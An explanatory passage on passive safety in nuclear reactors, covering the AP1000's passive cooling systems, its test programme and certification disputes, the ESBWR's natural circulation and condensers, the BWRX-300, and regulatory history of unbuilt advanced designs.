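If an AP1000 loses power from both the grid and its own generators, the control rods drop and the pumps stop. These include the pumps that feed water to the steam generators, which normally remove the decay heat. A passive heat exchanger then removes it instead. The exchanger is a bank of C-shaped tubes inside the refuelling tank, a large tank of borated water in the containment, slightly higher than the reactor's main pipes.

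According to *Passive Core Cooling System*, a chapter of an NRC training manual, the upper end of the exchanger is always open to the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor, so the tubes stay full of reactor water at full pressure. Valves at the lower end keep this water from moving. Compressed air holds them shut, so they open if the air supply fails, and the control system can also open them. The water in the tubes is as cool as the tank around it, and so much denser than the water in the reactor. Once the valves open, it sinks back towards the reactor and hot water follows it in at the top.

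The IAEA's *Status report 81* (2011) gives the exchanger's capacity as the decay heat 15 minutes after shutdown, which is about 50 MW by the decay-heat formula. Before then the core produces more heat than the exchanger can remove, and the water left in the steam generators absorbs the difference. The system is designed to cool the reactor water to 216°C within 36 hours.

The water in the refuelling tank meanwhile heats up until it boils, which takes about two hours according to the NRC manual and more than one hour according to the IAEA. Gangloff's *Westinghouse AP600 Advanced Nuclear Plant Design* also gives two hours, but for the smaller AP600, so the manual's figure may have been carried over from that design. Steam leaves the tank through vents, condenses on the inside of the steel vessel and runs down the wall into a gutter. The gutter normally drains to a sump, but when the heat exchanger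 starts, valves close the drain so that the water overflows into the refuelling tank.

If all the water came back, the tank would never run dry. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the description that the NRC certified, said the exchanger could remove decay heat in this way for an "indefinite time", a claim Westinghouse later had to give up.

The reactor also leaks a little. Two core makeup tanks replace the lost water, and they can do so for at least ten hours at a leak of 38 litres a minute, the most the plant's operating rules allow. If AC power has not returned after about 24 hours, the control system releases the reactor's pressure by opening valves while the batteries can still power them. From then on the plant cools itself as it would after a pipe break.

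### When a pipe breaks

A broken pipe is harder for a passive plant to deal with. The reactor runs at about 150 atmospheres, and a tank of water gains only a tenth of an atmosphere of pressure for each metre of height. An ordinary PWR has pumps that can force water in. The AP1000 has several sources of water for different pressures, and it deliberately lets steam out of the reactor until the last of them can drain in:

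1. The core makeup tanks act first. They hold cold borated water at the reactor's own pressure, because an open line joins the top of each tank to a pipe leading back to the reactor. Low pressure or a low water level in the pressurizer opens the valves beneath them. At first hot water replaces the cold water as it leaves. Once the connecting pipe contains steam, steam replaces it and the tanks drain faster.
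2. The falling level in either tank sets off the depressurization valves in four stages. The first three release steam from the pressurizer into the refuelling tank. The fourth opens the main hot pipes directly to the containment.
3. Two accumulators, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen, discharge when the reactor falls to about 48 atmospheres. Their flow is very large but lasts only minutes. After a large break they discharge early, because the break itself releases the pressure.
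4. When the pressure is less than one atmosphere above normal air pressure, the refuelling tank drains into the reactor by gravity.
5. By the time that tank is low, the escaped water has flooded the bottom of the containment. More valves open, and the water flows back to the reactor through screens. It boils in the core, condenses on the steel vessel and runs down again.

The last stage can begin within several hours if a line that feeds water to the reactor breaks. If no pipe has broken and the plant has depressurized after a long power failure, it may not begin for days.

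A burst pipe can tear off insulation, and this debris might block the narrow passages between fuel rods. The screens stop anything larger than 1.6 mm, and the designers specified metal insulation near the pipes because it does not shed fibres. Gravity drives a slower flow than pumps would, so the water carries less debris to the screens, but there is also less pressure to push it through a blockage. About 12 tonnes of trisodium phosphate sit in baskets at least 30 cm above the containment floor, where a small spill is unlikely to reach them. Floodwater dissolves the phosphate, which helps keep radioactive iodine in the water.

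The AP1000 has no relief valve like the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island because, according to the IAEA report, its pressurizer is large enough to do without one. But it has 20 depressurization valves, which open in stages, and opening the last stage by mistake would cause a serious loss of water. An interlock therefore keeps that stage shut until the pressure has fallen a long way, and two separate control cabinets must send the signal to open it.

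### Cooling the containment from outside

Air enters near the top of the shield building, flows down behind a baffle, turns at the bottom and rises past the hot steel to a chimney in the roof. The NRC's *Passive Containment Cooling System*, another chapter of the training manual, describes this path as always open, so nothing has to start the airflow.

The roof also contains a ring-shaped tank of water. When pressure in the containment rises past a set point, valves open in three lines from the tank, though one line is enough. Water falls into a bucket hanging just above the steel dome and spills through slots around the bucket's rim. Small dams on the dome spread the water into a film, which evaporates into the rising air. The tank's four outlet pipes start at different heights. As the level drops, the higher pipes run dry and the flow decreases, roughly matching the fall in decay heat without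 any instruments.

Adding up the decay heat shows how much water this takes. Integrating the decay-heat formula from shutdown to time *t* gives

E = 0.0825 P₀ [*t*^0.8 + *T*^0.8 − (*t* + *T*)^0.8]

where P₀ is the thermal power before shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running. For 3,400 MW, a year of operation and three days of cooling (259,200 seconds), the bracket is about 14,900 and E is about 4.2 million megajoules, or 4.2 terajoules. That is an average of 16 MW. The NRC manual's analyses assume that the roof water starts at 49°C. Heating a kilogram of it to 100°C and evaporating it takes about 2.5 MJ, so three days of decay heat would evaporate roughly 1,700 tonnes.

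The roof tank holds nearly 3,000 tonnes. It needs the surplus partly because some of the water runs off the steel without evaporating. A pipe break also releases heat already stored in the reactor's water, so the flow has to be greatest at the start. The water film does not cover the whole vessel, so Westinghouse assumed partial coverage in its analyses.

### Valves, batteries and the fourth day

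In Westinghouse's *AP1000® Nuclear Power Plant*, a description of the safety systems for customers, the company says they use no active machinery except "a few simple valves". Depressurization alone takes 20. The systems differ in what they need in order to start:

| System | What opens the path | If battery power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Air past the steel vessel | Nothing; always open | Works |
| Accumulators | Check valves, once reactor pressure falls | Work |
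| Passive heat exchanger, core makeup tanks | Air-operated valves | Valves open by themselves |
| Roof tank | Air-operated valves in two lines, a motor in the third | Two lines open by themselves |
| Depressurization, stages 1 to 3 | Battery-powered motors | Valves stay shut |
| Depressurization, stage 4 | Explosive valves | Valves stay shut |
| Draining the refuelling tank, recirculation | Explosive valves, most with check valves in series | Explosive valves stay shut |

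An explosive valve uses a small charge to open a sealed passage. It cannot leak in normal use and needs little maintenance, but it works only once, so staff cannot test an installed valve by opening it.

Most of the AP1000's emergency cooling therefore belongs to grade D of the IAEA's 1991 scheme, in which stored energy powers the system but a signal has to start it. The plant has four independent sets of batteries. The IAEA report says the plant could tolerate losing all battery power and its whole protection system during an attack. Judging by the table, it could do so for some time if the pipes were intact. After a pipe break, it would need the battery-powered valves.

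Nobody has to act for the first 72 hours in any accident that the licence covers. After that, someone should refill the roof tank. A second tank at ground level holds water for this, and two pumps can lift it. Three days after shutdown the core still produces 11 to 12 MW, enough to evaporate about 400 tonnes of water a day, or 5 litres a second. A small pump could supply that. Inside the containment, people only have to replace water that leaks out, and this can wait about a month, according to the NRC manual.

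Gangloff calculated that if nobody refilled the AP600's roof tank, the containment pressure would rise again and peak after about two weeks at 90 percent of its design pressure. The larger AP1000 depends more on its water. According to the IAEA report, with air cooling alone from the start, the pressure stays within the design limit for at least 24 hours if no pipe has broken. After a pipe break, it stays below the vessel's expected failure pressure for at least 24 hours.

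### What the AP600 tests covered

The utilities had ruled out any design that needed a prototype, so Westinghouse tested the parts of the AP600 separately and used the results to check its computer models. Gangloff, who worked for the company, describes five main groups of tests:

| Place | Scale | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon State University (the APEX loop) | One-quarter | 30 small pipe breaks, followed into long-term cooling |
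| Piacenza, Italy (SPES-2) | Full height and pressure | 13 small breaks, plus ruptured steam-generator tubes and steam lines |
| Casaccia, Italy | Full size and flow | 45 discharges of steam, or steam and water, through the depressurization system |
| Pittsburgh | Up to a one-eighth-scale containment | Steam inside; air outside, with and without water |
| University of Western Ontario | Wind-tunnel model | Effect of wind on the air cooling |

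The NRC also commissioned its own tests at ROSA, a Japanese facility it used to model the AP600 at full height and pressure but about a thirtieth of the volume.

No scale model reproduced everything at once. In natural circulation, the driving pressure is proportional to height and friction grows with the square of the speed, so in a loop a quarter as tall, the water moves half as fast. It covers a quarter of the distance in half the time, so an accident unfolds about twice as fast as in the real plant. A full-height loop keeps the right speeds, but if its volume is small, its pipes have to be narrow, and narrow pipes create more friction and lose more of their heat through their walls. Engineers needed several loops with different distortions to find out whether they could trust their models for the plant itself.

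Gangloff reports that the Oregon tests showed the core would stay cool after every loss of coolant, that the depressurization tests matched the models, and that wind did not matter. The containment tests indicated that water on the outside helped but was not strictly necessary, "even from the first moment of an event". He also says that engineers used some of the data to refine the models, so the models' agreement with those tests is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

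Westinghouse then applied these results to the AP1000, which has nearly twice the power. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor vessel kept its diameter, while the core grew from 145 fuel assemblies to 157 and from 12 feet tall to 14. The steam generators and pumps were bigger, and the containment was taller but no wider. Westinghouse also enlarged the core makeup tanks, the passive heat exchanger and the last stage of depressurization, because more decay heat produces more steam to vent. The IAEA report says the AP600 tests were shown to apply to the AP1000 "together with some additional tests", which included new runs at Oregon State in a modified loop.

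The AP1000 has a smaller safety margin than the AP600. If a main pipe breaks completely, the calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding is about 280°C below the regulatory limit in the AP600 and about 200°C below it in the AP1000.

A few questions could be answered only by testing a real plant. The NRC's licence conditions for Levy, a pair of AP1000s that Duke Energy planned in Florida, included a test of how the refuelling tank heats up. The design document calls for this test only at the first plant.

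### Certification and the backup systems that do not count

Westinghouse submitted the AP600's safety analysis in June 1992. The NRC approved the design in September 1998 and certified it in December 1999. The AP1000 took less time to review because it reused so much of the AP600, although the staff's draft evaluation still listed more than 170 open items. The NRC certified it in 2006 and approved an extensively amended version in December 2011. *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification* (Dalton, 2026) reports that the certification lasts until 2046, but that Westinghouse applied in April 2026 to renew and update it. The update would make Vogtle-4, in Georgia, the reference plant for future American units.

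During these reviews the NRC had to decide how to treat the plant's ordinary pumps and generators. An AP1000 has diesel generators, pumps that remove heat after shutdown and pumps that feed the steam generators, all meant to handle common faults before the passive systems have to start. Westinghouse did not class them as safety equipment, so they did not have to meet the strict rules for quality, testing and earthquake resistance. Much of the expected saving came from this.

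The AP600's safety still depends to some extent on its non-safety systems. Gangloff put the core damage frequency at 1.7 in 10 million per reactor-year counting all the plant's systems, and at 7.7 in a million, 45 times higher, counting only the safety systems. The higher figure easily meets the NRC's goal but only narrowly meets the utilities' limit of one in 100,000.

The NRC settled on a middle category in the mid-1990s, under a policy called "regulatory treatment of non-safety systems". The designer must identify which of these systems the plant relies on, for example to meet the NRC's risk goals or to keep the plant safe after the first 72 hours. The NRC then sets requirements according to how much each system matters. The AP1000's certification rule, as published by FindLaw, includes "investment protection short-term availability controls" for keeping such equipment ready for use. Despite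 the controls' name, the risk figures show that this equipment protects the core as well as the owner's investment.

These systems can also do harm. If a steam-generator tube ruptures and the ordinary pumps deliver too much water, they can overfill the damaged steam generator. A safety-grade system monitors the water level and shuts off the pumps if it gets too high.

### Two disputes about the buildings

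The shield building has to hold up the roof tank in an earthquake and protect the steel vessel from outside impacts. For the amended design, Westinghouse changed much of the wall from reinforced concrete to modules of concrete between steel plates. In October 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that it had not shown the building was strong enough. Westinghouse revised the design and tested samples of the modules. John Ma, a structural engineer on the NRC staff, formally dissented in 2010 because one type of module had failed in a brittle way, cracking suddenly instead of bending. His colleagues answered that Westinghouse would use that type only where the calculated loads were well below its strength. The NRC's advisory committee accepted this, and the commissioners approved the amended design.

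The other dispute was about rust. Arnold Gundersen, a nuclear engineer working for opponents of the AP1000, argued in 2010 that corrosion could eat through the steel vessel unnoticed, as it had through a steel liner at an existing plant. The liner in an ordinary plant has thick concrete behind it, but a hole in the AP1000's vessel would open into the stream of cooling air, which would carry any leak out through the chimney. The NRC and its advisory committee concluded that the thickness of the steel, its coating and regular inspections gave enough protection. According to the NRC manual, designers arranged the air baffle so that inspectors could see the steel behind it. The NRC's answer is reasonable, but it makes a passive barrier depend on people continuing to inspect it.

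### The water that did not all come back

The most instructive error, which came to light after certification, was that Westinghouse had overestimated how much water would return to the refuelling tank during a long loss of AC power. The tank then depends on steam condensing on the steel vessel and running back through the gutter. Water running down the wall can drip off ledges and fittings and land on the floor instead.

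By a rough calculation, the tank would produce about 1,700 tonnes of steam in three days. For every 10 percent of the steam that did not return, the tank would lose about 170 tonnes of water. Eventually the water level would drop below the top of the heat exchanger's tubes, and the exchanger would remove less heat.

The NRC staff expected the tank to last at least 72 hours without a refill and asked Westinghouse how long the exchanger could actually remove heat. They raised the question again in March 2014 during the review of Levy, according to Duke Energy's (2014) reply. They quoted the design document's claim that the exchanger could work indefinitely, alongside another passage that gave 72 hours. In a further filing, Duke Energy (2014) proposed saying instead that the exchanger removes heat "for an extended period of time".

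Duke also proposed adding downspouts to catch more of the water and return it to the tank, a change listed in *Departures and Exemption Requests*, part of the Levy licence application. The review was slow. According to the NRC's document library, Duke had sent its sixth supplement on the subject by May 2015. The NRC finished its safety evaluation of Levy a year later.

Despite the mistake, the core still had protection, because the plant could depressurize and drain the refuelling tank into the reactor if the heat exchanger failed. But the NRC had reviewed and certified the design twice before anyone corrected the mistake. Gangloff's account of the test programme covers the steel vessel and the sources of emergency water but mentions no test of the gutter that connects the vessel to the tank. Separate tests of each part could confirm that steam condensed on the steel without showing where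 the water went next.

In another late correction, Duke Energy had to account for errors that Westinghouse had found in its calculations of radiation doses in the control room. The settings on the radiation monitors that switch the room to its emergency air supply would not have kept doses within the limit in every accident the licence covers.

### What the calculated risk includes

The IAEA report gives the AP1000 a core damage frequency of 2.4 in 10 million per reactor-year, about 200 times lower than the 5 in 100,000 that Gangloff gives as typical of existing plants. His breakdown for the AP600 shows where the improvement comes from. The figures are core damage events per million reactor-years:

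| Cause | Existing plants | AP600 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power or all AC power | 6.6 | 0.001 | 6,600 times |
| Other disturbances without a pipe break | 13 | 0.005 | 2,600 times |
| Small pipe break | 8.0 | 0.010 | 800 times |
| Medium pipe break | 5.0 | 0.076 | 66 times |
| Large pipe break | 0.8 | 0.050 | 16 times |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.3 | 0.010 | 30 times |
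| Total, including other causes | 50 | 0.17 | about 290 times |

Passive cooling almost eliminates the danger from losing electricity. It helps much less with medium and large pipe breaks, which require many valves to open in the right order and account for three-quarters of the AP600's remaining risk.

The figure for vessel rupture is harder to explain, because none of the passive systems would stop a vessel from bursting. The difference must come from assumptions about the vessel itself. If the AP600's vessel were as likely to rupture as an older one, the total would be almost three times as high.

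Gangloff's table has no entries for fires, floods or earthquakes. At such low frequencies, one omitted hazard can easily add more risk than everything the analysts counted. The AP1000's designers assumed ground acceleration of up to 0.3 g. If stronger earthquakes had even a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrecking the cooling systems, they would add four times the total in the IAEA report. Sabotage and poor construction are also hard to include in such a calculation. Design mistakes are too, because analysts usually assume that equipment in good order will do what its designers intended. The gutter, for example, could have worked as built and still returned too little water.

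Operating experience cannot confirm the calculated rate either, because at that rate 100 AP1000s would be expected to damage one core in about 42,000 years. The claim that AP1000s are safer than older PWRs is well supported, since they do not need AC power or quick action by operators, and failures of each have caused or worsened real accidents. But the estimate that they are 200 times safer depends on how complete the calculation's list of possible accidents is.

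The designers also prepared for the calculation to be wrong. The NRC's *Severe Accidents*, a chapter of its AP1000 evaluation, says the Commission expects new designs to perform better than older ones even if the core melts. In an AP1000, operators would drain the refuelling tank into the space around the reactor vessel, so that water would cool the steel from outside and keep the molten fuel inside. This last defence uses gravity to move the water, but an operator has to decide to open the valves. The IAEA report puts the frequency of a large release of radioactivity at about 2 in 100 million per reactor-year, which implies that the containment would hold in about 11 of 12 core melts.

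## Natural circulation in the SBWR and ESBWR

The AP1000 still needs four large pumps to push water through its core in normal operation. GE designed the SBWR, its boiling-water reactor for the utilities' programme, without such pumps. Natural circulation moves the water even at full power, so a loss of electricity doesn't stop the flow. GE kept natural circulation when it enlarged the 600 MW SBWR into the ESBWR. The NRC's short design description, *Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor (ESBWR)*, gives the reactor's output as 4,500 MW of heat, enough for about 1,500 MW of electricity.

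### Why the vessel is tall

In a boiling-water reactor, water sinks through the downcomer, the gap between the core and the vessel wall. It turns at the bottom and rises through the core, where some of it boils. The steam goes to the turbine and the rest of the water returns to the downcomer. In the ESBWR, the mixture of steam and water leaving the core rises through a tall chimney. This mixture is much lighter than the water in the downcomer, and the difference in weight drives the flow.

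The formula for PIUS's density locks also gives the driving pressure here. At the ESBWR's working pressure of about 71 atmospheres, water in the downcomer has a density of roughly 760 kg/m³. If three-quarters of the chimney's volume is steam, the mixture has a density of about 210 kg/m³. Each metre of chimney then adds about 5,400 pascals, or a twentieth of an atmosphere. That is two and a half times what a metre of hot water contributed in PIUS, but far less than a pump can supply. GE therefore needed a tall chimney and little resistance to flow. To reduce the resistance, it opened up the downcomer and shortened the fuel from the usual 3.7 m to about 3 m.

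The height also helps in an accident. In the first hour after shutdown, a 4,500 MW reactor releases enough decay heat to boil away about 150 tonnes of water at working pressure. In a vessel 7 m wide, that is a depth of about 5 m. Each extra metre of water above the core therefore keeps the fuel covered for more than ten minutes longer, on average. Removing the pumps eliminated the large pipes that connected them to the vessel in older plants. A break in one of those pipes could drain water from around the core.

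The SBWR's core also had a low power density. If a fuel rod gets too hot, a film of steam forms around it and insulates it from the water. According to the National Research Council, the SBWR had a margin of more than 30 percent against this, compared with 10 percent in earlier designs.

Operators of most BWRs raise the power by speeding up the pumps, which sweeps steam bubbles out of the core and leaves more water to slow the neutrons. ESBWR operators instead use electric motors to move the control rods in small steps. In an emergency shutdown, water pressure drives the rods in. One objection during certification was that each hydraulic unit served two rods, so a single failure could disable both. The NRC answered in *Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor Design Certification* (2014) that the designers had kept the two rods of each pair apart, and that the motors could insert them if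 the hydraulic system failed.

Natural circulation had worked in commercial plants before. GE Vernova's *Natural Circulation in ESBWR*, a 2025 sales document, cites Humboldt Bay in California, which ran for 13 years, and Dodewaard in the Netherlands, which ran for 30. But both produced less than 70 MW. The company also says that BWRs of over 1,000 MW can reach about half power without their pumps, and that it calibrated its computer models with data from six such plants.

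In 1988, the pumps stopped at one of the six, LaSalle in Illinois, and its power swung more and more widely until the reactor scrammed. Steam bubbles reduce the power, but they take time to form and leave the core, so the correction can arrive late and make the next swing larger. These swings are most likely when power is high and flow is low. The ESBWR's chimney increases the flow, and partitions inside it steady the mixture of steam and water. The operating record strongly supports natural circulation itself, but the case for running a 1,500 MW plant this way at full power still relies on the models.

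### When the reactor is isolated

A fault in the turbine or a steam line can close valves that cut the reactor off from the turbine, its normal outlet for heat. Steam then goes to the isolation condensers, which are bundles of tubes in pools of water above the containment. It condenses inside the tubes, and the water drains back to the reactor by gravity. The reactor loses no water, but the pool water boils off into the atmosphere.

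The pipe that brings steam to each condenser is always open. A closed valve in the drain line keeps the tubes full of water, so little steam can enter. When the valve opens, the water runs into the reactor and steam takes its place. According to the NRC, this is the only valve that has to move to start the system, and it opens by itself if it loses power. The ESBWR's four condensers can together remove about 135 MW, which is more than the reactor's decay heat from about a minute after shutdown. The AP1000's passive heat exchanger can remove all of its reactor's decay heat only from 15 minutes after shutdown.

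The condensers can work for 72 hours without further action. By the decay-heat formula, the core would boil away about 2,200 tonnes of water in that time. A diesel-driven fire pump can then refill the pools. GE Vernova's *ESBWR passive safety* advertises more than seven days of cooling without AC power. This may be consistent with the NRC's 72-hour figure, because the diesel pump needs no AC power, though somebody has to make sure it runs.

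GE's early boiling-water reactors used isolation condensers, but most of its later plants used a pump driven by the reactor's own steam instead. The SBWR returned to isolation condensers and natural circulation, both older light-water practices.

Older isolation condensers failed to protect Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The unit's two condensers started automatically after the earthquake. Operators switched them off and on to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and both were off when the tsunami arrived. The loss of control power then closed more valves in their lines, and the core melted. Gravity could return the water to the reactor only if the valves were open, and the ESBWR's drain valve opens when control power is lost.

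### When a pipe breaks

If a steam pipe breaks inside the containment, steam fills the drywell, the space around the reactor vessel. Vent pipes carry the steam under the surface of the large suppression pool, where it condenses. GE filled the drywell with nitrogen to prevent hydrogen fires, and during the accident this nitrogen bubbles through the pool and collects above it.

A drop in the reactor vessel's water level triggers the depressurization valves. They release steam until the pressure in the vessel is close to that in the drywell, which takes about ten minutes. Explosive valves then open beneath raised pools inside the containment, and the water drains into the vessel by gravity over the next hour or two. An earlier version of the SBWR also had a steam injector, which Taylor and colleagues described as using leftover steam to force in water and make up for leaks.

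The cold water stops the boiling for a while. Steam in the drywell condenses, and the pressure there can drop below that above the suppression pool. When this happens, valves called vacuum breakers open to equalise the pressures, letting some nitrogen back into the drywell.

Eventually the water in the vessel boils again. Steam from the drywell rises into a second set of condensers, called the passive containment condensers, which sit in pools above the containment. These condensers have no valves and are always open to the drywell. The condensed water drains back towards the reactor and the pools boil, so the heat leaves the containment without any pumps.

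Everything up to this last stage depends on batteries. A commenter on the certification rule objected that depressurization, the gravity-fed pools and the backup boron injection all needed the same DC power supply. The NRC agreed that these systems lacked diversity in their power supply, and that losing all the batteries at once "would clearly be an event of substantial safety significance". It accepted the design because the isolation condensers start without power, and because concrete walls and watertight doors separate the four sets of batteries. That reasoning is good for a reactor with intact pipes but weaker after a large pipe break, because the condensers return only the steam that reaches them and cannot replace water that has escaped.

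If the core melted through the vessel, additional explosive valves would open to flood cooling channels in the floor below. High temperatures there would trigger the valves automatically, independently of the main safety batteries, whereas an AP1000 relies on its operators to start the flooding.

### Gas in the condensers

The passive containment condensers have no moving parts, but nitrogen can stop them from working. Steam carries the nitrogen to the cold tube walls, where the steam condenses and the nitrogen stays behind in a layer. Steam that arrives later has to diffuse through this layer to reach the wall, so much less of it condenses.

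GE's solution was a vent pipe from the bottom of each condenser to below the surface of the suppression pool. When gas clogs the tubes, less steam condenses and the pressure in the drywell rises. Once the pressure is high enough to overcome the water above the pipe's outlet, it pushes the gas into the pool, which clears the tubes and lets condensation recover. This cycle can repeat. *Experimental and analytical study of the effects of noncondensable gas*, which tested a single vertical tube in a pool, found that the cycles get shorter as the share of gas increases.

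Without a little nitrogen or air in their tubes, the condensers would remove more heat than the core produces as decay heat falls, and the drywell pressure would drop. The gas is heavier than steam, so it settles at the bottom of the tubes and covers part of their surface. This lets the condensers adjust to the decay heat without instruments.

GE and three Italian organisations tested a full-size prototype for the SBWR at the SIET laboratory in Italy, according to a test report in the NRC's files. Whole-system tests took place at PANDA, a Swiss facility with nearly full-height vessels, electric heaters in place of a core, and one-fortieth of the ESBWR's volume and power. *PANDA asymmetric-configuration passive decay heat removal test results* describes the first series, which dealt with the SBWR and included uneven mixtures of steam and gas. *PUMA-PCCS separate effect tests and RELAP5 code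 evaluation in PUMA* reports condenser tests at Purdue University that the NRC paid for, so not all the evidence comes from the vendor's programme.

Bandurski, Huggenberger and colleagues, in *Influence of the Distribution of Non-Condensibles on Passive Containment Condenser Performance*, compared two of the harder PANDA tests for the ESBWR. They ran only two of the facility's three condensers, each of which was removing close to 400 kW before the gas arrived:

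| | Air test | Helium test |
|---|---|---|
| Gas added, starting four hours into the test | About 50 kg in half an hour | About 29 kg in two hours |
| Lowest heat removal, both condensers together | About 500 kW | About 500 kW |
| Where the gas went | Nearly all to the space above the suppression pool | Partly there; some stayed at the top of the drywell |
| Afterwards | Condensers cleared in about 2,000 seconds | Condensers kept venting until the test ended |

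The condenser nearest the air supply lost half its capacity almost at once. Both condensers recovered after the air flow stopped, but the containment pressure stayed higher because the air was trapped above the suppression pool.

Helium stood in for the hydrogen that a badly damaged core would release. Because helium is lighter than steam, it tends to rise inside the tubes, away from the vent at the bottom. Temperature readings suggested that the mixture flowed down through some tubes and back up through others, and that enough of it reached the bottom for the vent to work. The test shows that the condensers can vent a light gas, but not how high the pressure would go in a real core-melt accident, because Bandurski and colleagues did not try to reproduce a particular one.

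GE Hitachi, the joint venture that took over the design, made further changes during certification. Radiation splits some of the reactor's water into hydrogen and oxygen, which could collect in the condensers and explode, so GE Hitachi strengthened the condensers to withstand this. It also added fans to the vent lines to lower the containment pressure after the first 72 hours, so the plant uses powered equipment from then on.

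The isolation condensers have a similar problem. They can start without power, but from four hours into an accident the control system periodically opens vent valves to clear gas from them. The NRC notes that these valves need electricity to open, so keeping the condensers fully effective depends on the batteries.

### From the SBWR to the BWRX-300

GE applied for certification of the SBWR in 1992 and gave up on it in 1996. The simpler equipment had not saved enough money to make a 600 MW plant competitive. GE worked with European utilities on a larger version, the European Simplified Boiling Water Reactor. The E later stood for "Economic".

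| | SBWR | ESBWR | BWRX-300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 600 MW | About 1,500 MW | 300 MW |
| Heat | 2,000 MW | 4,500 MW | 870 MW |
| Height of vessel | About 25 m | About 28 m | About 26 m |
| Width of vessel | 6 m | 7 m | 4 m |

A natural-circulation reactor has to be tall whatever its power. The ESBWR produces more than twice the heat of the SBWR in a vessel with only about 1.6 times the volume, which spreads much of the cost of the structure over more output. Taylor and colleagues had doubts about passive plants much above 600 MW, but the ESBWR showed that designers could at least produce one that worked on paper and get the regulator to approve it.

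GE applied for certification in August 2005. The NRC finished its main safety evaluation in March 2011, the month of the Fukushima accident, and declined requests to wait for lessons from it. It then spent much of the next three years on the analysis of the steam dryer, an ordinary BWR component that removes droplets from the steam. The NRC (2014) announced in September 2014 that it had approved the certification rule.

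Utilities had named the ESBWR in applications for five sites, but by then Entergy had suspended two, in Mississippi and Louisiana, and Exelon had withdrawn a third, in Texas. The NRC licensed the other two, Fermi 3 in Michigan in 2015 and North Anna 3 in Virginia in 2017, but neither owner ordered a reactor. Electricity demand was flat, gas was cheap, and the AP1000 had reached the market years earlier. A certificate and a site licence removed much of the regulatory risk that had worried utilities in the 1980s, but no utility was willing to pay for the first plant.

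GE Hitachi then designed a much smaller version, the BWRX-300. It keeps the chimney, natural circulation and isolation condensers, but omits the ESBWR's gravity-fed pools and suppression pool. If a large pipe breaks, valves attached directly to the reactor vessel close and stop the leak. The condensers can then cool the isolated reactor for about seven days without anyone refilling their pools. Omitting the other pools saves a great deal of concrete and equipment, but it requires the valves to close quickly against escaping steam or water.

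The BWRX-300 has a buyer, Ontario Power Generation, which plans to finish the first unit at Darlington, Ontario, by the end of 2030. Canada's nuclear regulator licensed its construction in April 2025. The provincial government put the cost of four units at C$20.9 billion, or about C$17,000 per kilowatt. In the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority applied in May 2025 to build one at Clinch River, the site of the cancelled breeder reactor, and the NRC aimed to complete its review by December 2026. No BWRX-300 was operating in late 2026.

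## Why PIUS, the MHTGR and PRISM were not built

PIUS, the MHTGR and PRISM each needed a full-size first plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars. No utility wanted to pay for one, and Congress stopped funding the two American designs in the mid-1990s. The NRC raised difficult questions about all three but did not reject any of them. Even the SBWR and ESBWR never found a buyer, although they used familiar technology and the SBWR came out of the utilities' own programme.

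### What the NRC asked of unfamiliar reactors

Weinberg's group had hoped that the NRC would relax its detailed rules for a reactor that could not melt. The Commission did not promise this in its 1986 policy on advanced reactors. In the 2008 revision, quoted in *Regulatory history of non-light-water reactors in the U.S* (Samanta, Diamond and Horak, 2020), the Commission expects advanced reactors to protect the public at least as well as current LWRs, and also to have "enhanced margins of safety" or simpler, inherent or passive ways to perform their functions. According to the NRC's safety evaluation of PRISM, the staff took "current" LWRs to mean the evolutionary designs then under review, such as GE's ABWR, so a new kind of reactor had to match improved plants that nobody had yet finished building.

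The NRC offered vendors an early review before they applied for certification. Its staff would comment on a conceptual design, point out the main safety questions and judge whether the planned research would answer them. The review was not an approval. For the MHTGR, *Draft Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Modular High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor*, by King, Williams and Wilson, runs to about 320 pages. According to Samanta and colleagues' summary of the review, the staff liked how slowly the core heated up but worried about metal parts exposed to hot helium for long periods, and about air or moisture reaching the graphite.

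The NRC staff reviewed PRISM from 1986 to 1994. They found eight areas in which the design departed from guidance written for LWRs, and considered only one, the control room and remote shutdown area, ineligible for an exception. They concluded that there were "no obvious impediments" to licensing PRISM. ABB also sent the NRC a conceptual design of PIUS for an informal review.

In 1993 the staff took the questions these designs raised to the commissioners in a single paper, SECY-93-092, which also covered the Canadian CANDU 3 reactor. Chilk (1993), in *SECY-93-092*, recorded that all the commissioners approved the staff's recommendations. Two mattered a great deal to the vendors. The staff would not rule out a reactor merely because it had no control rods, as in PIUS, or because boiling coolant could increase its power, as in PRISM, but the designer would have to show that the plant was safe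 anyway.

Light-water designs also raised many policy questions. In the same month, *Policy, Technical, and Licensing Issues Pertaining to Evolutionary and Advanced Light-Water Reactor* (Taylor, 1993), a paper from the NRC's executive director to the commissioners, covered 42 issues, while SECY-93-092 covered ten. The lists are not comparable item by item, but they suggest that open policy questions alone did not stop a design. GE and Westinghouse had sponsors who would pay for the work needed to answer them, and had already applied for certification. The vendors of the MHTGR and PRISM expected certification in 2002 and 2003.

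### The MHTGR's missing containment

General Atomics wanted to leave out the strong, nearly airtight building that surrounds an ordinary reactor, and argued that the coatings on the fuel particles already served the same purpose. The Department of Energy, which sponsored the design, told the NRC that "no further meaningful improvement in public risk" was possible at a reasonable cost.

This argument required very good fuel. The National Research Council estimated that each core would contain about nine billion particles, so if one in 100,000 were defective, there would be 90,000 bad ones. The Council's committee expected safety inspectors to concentrate on the fuel factory for as long as it operated. Oak Ridge did not expect to have data confirming the fuel's performance before 1994.

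The department weakened its case by planning a containment for a military version of the MHTGR, which would have made tritium for nuclear weapons. It explained that the military project could not wait for the fuel tests, and that the military reactor would use different, highly enriched fuel. Both reasons were sensible, but by giving the first, the department conceded the reviewers' point that nobody had yet shown the fuel to be good enough to replace a containment building.

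The NRC also had to decide how to estimate the radioactivity an accident might release. For LWRs, it assumed a large release from the fuel into the containment. The MHTGR's designers wanted to calculate the release from the physics of each accident, an approach called a mechanistic source term. The result would show whether the plant needed a conventional containment and influence how large an area around it needed an evacuation plan.

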